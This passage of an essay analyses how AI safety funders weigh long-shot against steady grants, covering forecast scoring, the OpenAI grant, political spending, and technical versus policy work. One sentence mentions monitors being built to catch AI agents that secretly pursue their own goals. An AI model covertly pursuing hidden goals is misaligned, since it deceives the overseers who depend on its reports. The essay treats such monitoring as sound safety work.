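Its disappointments include the gene drives and the pandemic policy campaign mentioned earlier, along with science projects that stalled. The funder deserves credit for publishing them. But a list the funder chose itself can't show how well it picks projects, because the list leaves out the number of attempts. Suppose two funders each back 1,000 long shots. One has a 2% success rate and can expect 20 hits, while the other has a 0.5% rate and can expect five. Both can easily list three hits, yet in the example of the $10 million grants, the first funder does better than steady work and the second does worse.

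The list also doesn't show what would have happened without the money. Baker was already a leader in his field and might have found another backer, although Coefficient Giving says that traditional funders were reluctant. The case that the money made a difference is stronger for the housing movement, because earlier reforms had repeatedly failed and few others were paying for new ones.

That example also suggests that funders don't have to identify a large success at the start, since it is much easier to recognise one from early results than to predict it. Coefficient Giving increased its support after the first activists turned out to be more credible and influential than it had expected.

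### Forecasts that funders have checked

A fairer test is to write down predictions before making a grant and score all of them later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results of doing this at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants, such as whether a charity would hire specific people by a given date, and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

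Forecast accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Their probabilities were mostly about right on average, but the staff were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that the person who made a forecast usually also scored it.

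For events that they thought had less than a 10% chance, their average forecast was 6%, but 12% happened. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in 198 forecasts. Events that its researchers considered 10 to 20% likely happened 25% of the time, while events they considered likely happened a bit less often than predicted.

Noisy forecasts should be moved towards the base rate, just as noisy estimates of value should. Open Philanthropy's staff made forecasts about events that happened about half the time, so it made sense to move a 6% forecast upwards. This doesn't show that long shots in general do better than people expect. If only one ambitious project in 500 ever removes a large part of the risk from AI, a 2% forecast that a project will do so probably ought to move down. The staff's forecasts were also about milestones, and a team can meet every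 milestone without having any effect on the problem.

GiveWell has also begun to check the actual impact of its grants. It estimates that New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated, was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell first thought. A 2021 grant to fortify flour did far better than expected, while one for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did about as well as expected. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the researcher Alex Cohen calls its pre-grant estimates "pretty noisy". These programmes deliver well-studied treatments to people researchers can count. If estimates for them can be wrong by a factor of two, the estimated odds of an untried idea in AI safety could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

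### Why AI safety grants are harder to score

A successful AI safety grant helps prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the $10 million long shot has a 2% chance of reducing it to 19%. If the dangerous period then passes without a catastrophe, the funder should be only slightly more confident that its grant worked. The chance that it did rises from 2% to 2.02%, because humanity would probably have survived anyway.

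Waiting for the outcome is also slow, and old predictions may be of little use by then. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and learned little, partly because many were too vague to score.

Funders therefore look at nearer-term results. The AI safety successes that Coefficient Giving listed in October 2025 are mostly things that grantees produced and others adopted. Developers use the Cybench tests before releasing models, and a training charity has taught more than 4,500 people. These are good signs, but adoption of the tests is evidence of impact only if they change what developers do. Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety work more valuable. A list of successful grants would not show such a mistake. In Coefficient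 Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger writes that he had struggled for years to state the organisation's track record crisply. The summary he then gives begins with steady work, the lives saved by evidence-backed health programmes.

In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a more candid retrospective from a much smaller funder, the blogger Scott Alexander reviews two rounds of grants totaling about $3 million across many fields. To his disappointment, people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy teams, although one such team built Manifold, a successful prediction market. When he had liked an idea but doubted that it would lead to anything, he was nearly always right to doubt it. This suggests some ability to pick, though it is his own impression, and hindsight may have made the pattern seem clearer than it was.

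His best AI safety result is probably Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group that he credits with getting the country's government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. He thinks the group's achievements alone repay much of the whole programme's cost. But he admits that such results are only intermediate, since a government's promises matter only if they prevent a disaster. He also mentions grantmakers who funded a lobbying group that looked excellent, and who now worry that it did harm by drawing attention away from better groups.

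*When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) measures success as an investor would, treating early donations to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, as if they had bought shares. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. In June 2026 it announced a merger into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for that grant, then by this measure the early donations returned 53 times their value.

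They evidently picked something that a much larger funder later wanted, which takes skill. But the return measures Coefficient Giving's opinion, and nobody has yet checked whether that opinion is right. AI safety projects have no paying customers to test them, so donors could keep passing a project on to larger and larger funders without ever finding out whether it works.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes an attempt to measure the difference that money makes. In August 2026 the company's AI forecaster estimated how likely 18 AI safety projects were to be taken up by outsiders, with and without a grant. It estimated that $1 million would raise the campaign group ControlAI's chance of winning 250 parliamentarians' support from 39% to 70%. For Timaeus, $589,000 would raise the chance of two outside groups using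 its methods from 46% to only 49%. A group that was an excellent investment for its first donors can be a poor one for later donors. The forecasts were written down before the results, so people will be able to score them after 2028. They cover uptake, though, which the post describes as a proxy for impact.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Sometimes a grant's effects may be enormous, yet people still can't agree whether they were good. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence the safety work of an organisation that might build very powerful AI.

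The case for the grant is that it gave someone worried about catastrophe a say in how OpenAI was run, at a time when few people with power over AI took the danger seriously. The case against it is that it gave money and respectability to a company that later did more than any other to start a commercial race. OpenAI might also have grown in much the same way without it. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what OpenAI and its rivals would have done without the grant, which is still unclear nearly ten years later. Coefficient Giving doesn't include the grant among its examples of hits and disappointments, or in its 2025 list of AI safety successes.

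Judged as an investment, the grant would be one of the best ever made, because the nonprofit that received it had $167 billion in assets by the end of 2025. But the critics regret that growth. Identifying an organisation that will become important is a different skill from identifying one that will make the world safer, and evidence of the first skill is easy to mistake for evidence of the second.

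For a grant like this, the main concern is the chance of harm. The two-sided $10 million grant, with its 10% chance of cutting the risk by 40 basis points, beats the steady grant as long as its chance of raising the risk by 20 basis points is below 15.5%. If a backfire would be as large as a success, that limit falls to about 7.8%. A funder who can't tell ten years later whether a grant's chance of harm was below such a limit has little basis for claiming to have known beforehand.

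### How much skill is enough

The long shot can't backfire, so it only needs a true chance of success above 0.9% to beat the steady grant. Whether a funder's picks reach that level depends on how good the average ambitious proposal is and how much better than average the funder's picks are.

The table shows the expected value of a long shot, in basis points, for four levels of skill at picking hits. In the second column, the funder recognises hits about as well as NIH scores predict which half of good proposals will be cited more, so its picks are 1.16 times as likely to succeed as the average. In the third, its picks are twice as likely to succeed. In the last, the funder is the very good reviewer from the earlier example, who approves half of all hits and only a tenth of everything else.

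| Average chance of success | Picked at random | Slight skill | Twice the average | Very good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the average ambitious proposal has a 2% chance of success, a funder could choose among them at random and still do better than with steady grants. If the average is 0.1%, even the very good reviewer should stick to steady grants. Slight skill changes the decision only when the average is between about 0.78% and 0.9%. So the funder's good judgement, the usual defence of hits-based giving, may matter less than whether the field produces enough good ideas to choose from.

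The threshold depends on the other guesses. If success would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the long shot needs a 1.8% chance of success, and the original estimate of 2% is only just above that. If steady grants actually achieve half as much as assumed, a 0.45% chance is enough.

Funding in stages can make up for not knowing in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose that ambitious projects have a 0.5% chance of success, which is too low to justify funding them without more information. The funder spends the first $1 million of each project's $10 million on a pilot. Every project that would succeed passes, but so do a fifth of the others. Funding only those that pass yields about 1.8 basis points per $10 million, twice as much as steady work. This advantage depends on how informative the pilot is. If half of the projects that would have succeeded fail the pilot, the yield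 drops to 0.89 basis points, just below that of steady work.

A funder is unlikely to learn from experience which row of the table it is in. Even if successes were visible, it would need about 150 failures in a row, costing $1.5 billion, to reject a 2% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. Since successes mostly aren't visible, a funder can only test how well it predicts earlier outcomes, such as which ideas will survive a pilot. It could set aside a little money for proposals it would normally reject, choose among them by lottery, and see whether its favourites do any better.

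## How attitude to risk changes the choice between technical and policy work

Funders who can't pick the best ambitious projects in advance may still believe that one kind of work succeeds more often than another. Many people in AI safety think alignment research is more likely to succeed than policy work. In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter wrote that alignment research seems "a more plausible bet to many people than winning a lobbying competition". The commenter argued that if researchers solve alignment without making AI much more costly or less capable, the leading companies will adopt the solution because safe AI is easier to sell, whereas advocates have to beat an industry that will be raising hundreds of billions of dollars.

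The commenter was replying to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. Green-Lowe was comparing advocacy with policy research, not with technical work. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, an overview of his series of posts, he estimates that there are three governance researchers for every advocate and calls this ratio backwards. He told the commenter that he had no complaints about technical research, and agreed that companies would adopt most good technical ideas soon after someone invented them. The exchange contains a clear argument that alignment research is more likely to succeed, but neither of them tested it, and the commenter didn't consider it conclusive.

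### Whether companies would adopt a solution

AI companies fund some outside alignment research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. But this donation costs OpenAI far less than delaying a product would. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expects competition to push firms to release models even when they understand that serious harm is probable.

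That is one person's opinion, but it shows why a solution's drawbacks matter. Even without a law, developers would probably adopt a safeguard that added 1% to the cost of running a model, but they probably wouldn't adopt one that made the model half as useful unless every competitor had to use it too.

A single developer without safeguards can also cause a disaster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, says that technical work is "only half of the picture" and that governance is at least as important. One reason is that safeguards against misuse do little good unless all the leading developers have them. If each developer had an independent 90% chance of adopting a safeguard, the chance that all of them would adopt it would be 59% with five developers and 35% with ten.

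### Whether advocates have to outspend the industry

The commenter also argues that policy work means winning a spending contest. The two sides of the AI industry fought one in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. According to Newsday, the act requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against risks that could injure more than 50 people.

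Groups that favour AI regulation spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent $8 million against him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Both sides used super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. About $15 million of the support for Bores came from Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

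Bores lost, although his supporters had outspent his opponents by more than two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and promised to pursue the same agenda on AI. So although the $19 million failed to elect Bores, his defeat probably did little damage to the cause.

For the same reason, a victory might have achieved little. Suppose the $19 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that he would have had a 10% chance of passing a federal law that Lasher couldn't. On those invented figures, the money bought a 2% chance of a law. Spending it on a friendly candidate in a safer seat would have been even worse value if the candidate's rival had the same views.

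The campaign may have had other effects. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to signal to other politicians. Public First's message is that legislators who lead on AI regulation can count on support. A $19 million defeat makes that promise credible but not very attractive. The industry's message may have been weakened more, because Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and he finished second.

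One primary isn't enough to show how much money matters, especially since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. But the industry also did badly in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success that night to anger about data centres. Advocates with popular opinion on their side evidently don't need to match the industry's spending in every race.

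Elections are only one stage of policy work, though. Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the modified version that became law. A rich industry may be good at getting bills changed even if it struggles to get its preferred candidates elected.

Political spending also shows how little a high success rate can mean. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. A safety group could get an impressive record in the same way, and a funder who wanted safe bets might reward it for spending money where it changed nothing. (Backing sure winners can still buy goodwill, but the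 success rate doesn't measure that.)

### Why MIRI moved to policy

MIRI compared the same two kinds of work and concluded that policy was more likely to succeed. After years of technical research, MIRI (2024) said that alignment researchers were "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed too, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. It had become more hopeful about policy in 2023, when officials and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected.

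MIRI and the commenter both prefer the work they think is more likely to succeed, so they disagree about the odds rather than about how much risk to accept. A funder can't settle that disagreement by deciding how cautious to be.

MIRI's pessimism about research is open to challenge. A reader of the announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, slow progress is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. The same reader pointed out that conceptual advances can come suddenly, as special relativity did after physicists had spent decades looking for an ether that didn't exist. But MIRI could accept all of this and still doubt that a breakthrough would come in time.

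Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented for a different reason. She thought MIRI's staff could contribute more through research, particularly research that would help regulators set safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, New York has a reporting law, but governments have not agreed to the international halt that MIRI wants.

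### Steady and ambitious work of both kinds

Technical and policy work each include both steady projects and long shots, so neither is safe in general. Testing and monitoring are good examples of steady technical work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names 11 recipients of just over $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. The team will almost certainly produce a monitor, which will probably catch some bad behaviour and miss some.

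Steady work can also receive large amounts of funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, partly to expand its data and its tests of what models can do.

Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus merged into, is a much bigger gamble. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July, is the funder's largest for AI safety so far. It equals about 350 average-sized grants from the Frontier Model Forum's list. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organisations' first conversation.

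Resolution wants stronger reasons for trusting AI than good behaviour in tests, because that behaviour may not carry over to situations that researchers can't control. One of its goals is to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough time and data and certain assumptions about how training works. Resolution calls its projects bets, "all of which could fail", and knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. It also plans to have AI systems do much of the research, and is not confident that this will work in time.

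Resolution's approaches also share some risks. Suppose it pursues five, each with an independent 5% chance of success if automation works in time. If it does, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. If automation has only a 50% chance of working in time, the overall chance falls to 11%, and if companies then have a 50% chance of adopting the result, it falls to about 6%.

The grant money could instead fund 16 of the hypothetical $10 million steady grants, which would together cut the risk of catastrophe by an expected 14.4 basis points. With a 6% chance of success, Resolution would have to cut the risk by about 2.5 percentage points to match them. That would be a huge achievement for one organisation, though it would remove only an eighth of the danger if the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

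Within policy work, advising on technical standards is a comparatively safe bet. MIRI's staff took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers in 2024 and 2025, and tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned AI. Someone who does this competently has a good chance of improving a few clauses. Such work can also be useful without any new law. Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* lists changes to a voluntary industry standard among the possible goals of advocacy.

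A campaign to stop the development of dangerous AI is at the other extreme. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose halting work on dangerous capabilities while keeping today's safe applications available. MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its activities in 2025. According to MIRI (2025), these included a bestselling book about the danger, which several members of Congress said had affected their thinking. MIRI considers it too early to judge the book's impact. The campaign will fail if the major powers don't sign an agreement, however much attention it attracts.

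The table gives a rough judgement of the four examples under each meaning of "safe".

| | Tests and monitors | Resolution's research | Advice on standards | Campaign for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to achieve something | Yes, usually a working tool | Some results, but probably no solution | Yes, usually better wording | Attention, but probably no treaty |
| Unlikely to do harm | Fairly, though a weak test can reassure people | Unclear, since aligned AI may be easier to misuse | Fairly, though a weak standard can delay a strong one | Unclear, since less careful developers may gain |
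| Odds well known | For making the tool, not for its effect on risk | No | For changing the text, not for its effect on risk | No |
| Useful in many futures | Yes, if future models are similar enough | Mainly if research can outpace the danger | Yes, if developers follow standards | Mainly if the major powers cooperate |

The steady technical project and the steady policy project have more in common with each other than either has with the long shot in its own field. A funder who calls technical work the safer bet is probably comparing tests with a campaign for a halt. Someone who compared Resolution with standards advice would say policy work is safer.

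Technical research can do harm by succeeding, even if people are right in their common assumption that failed research only wastes money, whereas failed advocacy can make AI policy partisan or leave a country with bad rules. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because AI that does what people want will also serve people who want to do harm. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that good governance seems essential for preventing misuse.

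Failed research can also help policy. If Resolution finds only obstacles, it intends to publicise them, and it stayed independent of the AI companies partly to make this easier. Evidence that alignment is very hard could do more to bring about a halt than another book would.

### Clatterbuck's ranking

Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, ranked a few AI projects by how they might look to people with different kinds of risk aversion. She put governance and evaluations in the safest group. A pause in AI development looked a bit riskier, and attempts to design and deploy new kinds of AI agents looked riskiest, though their expected value could be high. She warned that this part of her talk was speculative, and left detailed judgements to people with more expertise.

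Her first concern was that an action could backfire. A pause could let malicious developers get ahead, and a new agent could itself be dangerous. Her second concern was predictability. You can predict fairly well what will happen if you give a hospital protective equipment, but not if you change a country's political system. She thinks effects are hardest to predict when an action transforms the system around it or when people can respond to it in complicated ways.

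That second point counts against some of the work she rated as safe. Governance tries to change how companies and officials behave, and they will respond. She herself notes that a law meant to prevent nuclear war might make it more likely. Her top rating therefore suits limited measures, such as reporting rules, much better than governance in general.

Clatterbuck also stressed persistence, meaning how long a project keeps the risk down. Her example of a short-lived success is a law that Congress overturns after five years. If that law cut the risk by 10 basis points a year, the total reduction would be about 50 basis points. A technical method that cut the risk by only 4 basis points a year but lasted 20 years would reduce it by about 80.

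A technical safeguard may stop working when developers change how they build AI, so technical work doesn't always outlast policy work. How long the work lasts also matters less if most of the danger lies in the next few years. A law that lasts five years may then cover nearly all of the danger, and a method that takes ten years to develop may come too late.

Clatterbuck's ranking doesn't favour either kind of work as a whole. Her safest group includes both policy and technical projects, the pause is policy, and the riskiest entry is technical. (Many people would call designing new agents capability research rather than safety work, so its position says little about alignment research.)

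### What each attitude recommends

A funder who wants to be fairly sure of achieving something should choose tests or advice on standards over Resolution or a campaign for a halt. This caution favours technical work over policy work only if the funder counts a finished monitor as an achievement but not an improved clause in a standard. Funders can easily make that distinction, because a tool is more visible than a contribution to a document with hundreds of authors.

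Funders who are indifferent to risk should compare expected values project by project, and may well support both long shots. Funders who are risk-averse about the world should do the same if catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes that matter, because everyone should then prefer whatever makes survival most likely.

Funders may choose differently if they most fear a long AI dictatorship, which Clatterbuck suggests could be worse than extinction. Alignment research could strengthen such a regime by giving its rulers AI systems that obey them, so these funders have a particular reason to support policy work that limits who can control advanced AI.

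A funder who dislikes unknown odds should be wary of ambitious projects in both technical and policy work. The Rethink Priorities estimates suggest that a project looks worst when it will probably have no effect and could easily do harm if it has one. A campaign for a halt may fit that description better than Resolution does, though the difference is smaller if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right about misuse. Such a funder could pay for a study of how foreign developers would respond to a pause before funding a campaign for one.

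Spreading effort across possible futures means supporting both technical and policy work, and diminishing returns strengthen the case for supporting both. But this doesn't tell a funder where the next dollar should go. To decide that, it helps to know whether success in one kind of work can replace success in the other.

### When one success needs the other

Suppose technical work has a 50% chance of finding a reliable way to align advanced AI, and policy work has an independent 20% chance of securing rules that stop anyone from building it recklessly. On these numbers, technical work is the surer bet.

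If humanity needs both technical success, which has a 50% chance, and policy success, which has a 20% chance, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Raising the chance of policy success from 20% to 21% raises the overall chance to 10.5%, while raising the chance of technical success from 50% to 51% raises it only to 10.2%. A one-point increase in the chance of policy success therefore helps two and a half times as much, because technical success is so often wasted without policy success.

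If success in either technical or policy work is enough to prevent catastrophe, it happens only if both fail. With a 50% chance that technical work fails and an 80% chance that policy work fails, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%. Raising the chance of technical success by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to that figure, and doing the same for policy adds 0.5.

| What humanity needs | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Gain from one more point of technical success | Gain from one more point of policy success |
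|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Either one | 60% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Technical success only | 50% | 1 point | 0 points |

Technical work has the same 50% chance of success in every row, but whether it should get the next dollar depends on which row is true. If raising the chance of success by one percentage point costs the same in each field, the safer bet is the better use of that dollar when either success would be enough, and the riskier bet is better when both are needed.

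Nobody does know, but there is a simple rule for someone torn between the first two rows. Let *m* be the probability that humanity needs both successes, and let *t* and *p* be the chances of technical and policy success. The expected gains from one more point are then:

- Technical: *m* × *p* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*)
- Policy: *m* × *t* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *t*)

The technical gain minus the policy gain is (*t* − *p*) × (1 − 2*m*). If technical success is more likely than policy success, this difference is positive when *m* is below 50% and negative when *m* is above 50%. So a funder should back the field more likely to succeed if either success alone would probably be enough, and the other field if humanity probably needs both. The size of the gap between the 50% and 20% chances of success affects how much the choice matters, but not which field to back.

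The last row is closest to the commenter's argument. If a solution to alignment is cheap and every company adopts it, no law is needed. If it is expensive, someone has to find it and someone else has to make companies use it, as in the first row. A funder who considers only these two possibilities should give the next dollar to technical work if the chance of a cheap solution is above 23%. At exactly 23%, a point in either field adds about 0.38 points. The case for alignment research therefore doesn't require confidence that companies will behave well, but it fails if a useful solution is almost sure to be expensive.

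MIRI's view is closer to the first row. MIRI has become more pessimistic that alignment research can succeed unless policy gives researchers more time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's concern about misuse also supports that row, since a world with aligned AI and no effective rules might still end in disaster. However, a permanent and well-enforced halt would prevent an AI catastrophe without any technical success, which supports the second row.

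Raising the chance of success by one percentage point may not cost the same in each field. If humanity needs both technical and policy work to succeed, policy work remains the better use of money until a point there costs more than two and a half times as much as a technical point. The low chance of policy success is some evidence that points there are expensive, but not proof, because an underfunded field with poor prospects can still offer cheap improvements, and a field with good prospects may have already made its cheap ones.

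The two chances probably also depend on each other. A reliable test gives regulators something to require, and a legal requirement gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. If success in one field makes success in the other more likely, each extra point has a second benefit that the table leaves out. Green-Lowe's distinction also matters here, because a policy paper that nobody promotes may not raise the chance of policy success at all.

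### Who can do the work

A foundation can quickly move $10 million from technical work to policy work or back, but it can't move the people who would spend it. The commenter in the discussion with Green-Lowe pointed out that few people have the skills for both alignment research and advocacy. MIRI's own move took years. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards policy and communications in 2023. MIRI (2024) still described hiring and training new staff as its main focus of the past year.

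Personal fit can easily outweigh the difference between the fields. Suppose a talented engineer could raise the chance of technical success by four times as much as she could raise the chance of policy success after retraining. Even if humanity needs both, a percentage point of policy success is worth only two and a half times as much as a point of technical success, so she should stay in technical work. Someone who would be equally good at either should go into policy when both are needed. If either success is enough, a gifted advocate should stay in policy as long as he could raise the chance of success there by more than 1.6 times as much as in research.

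Some technical people can help with policy without becoming lobbyists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) surveys the technical problems that hinder AI governance, although it warns that solving them all would not solve AI governance. MIRI's governance team, for instance, wants to work out how to verify what computer chips are doing in a way that stops their owners from tampering with the evidence. An engineer who understands chips could help with this work much sooner than she could learn to win votes in Congress.

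Money can also bring new people into the field instead of moving those already in it. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By contrast, Resolution, which doesn't plan to train beginners, admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could found other organisations, because it is trying to hire the same people.

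A funder who decides that the next dollar should go to policy work may find nobody good to give it to. The funder could pay to train advocates, but if advanced AI is only a few years away, many of them will be ready too late. In the meantime, funding a strong technical project may do more good than funding a weak policy one, even if policy work is needed more.
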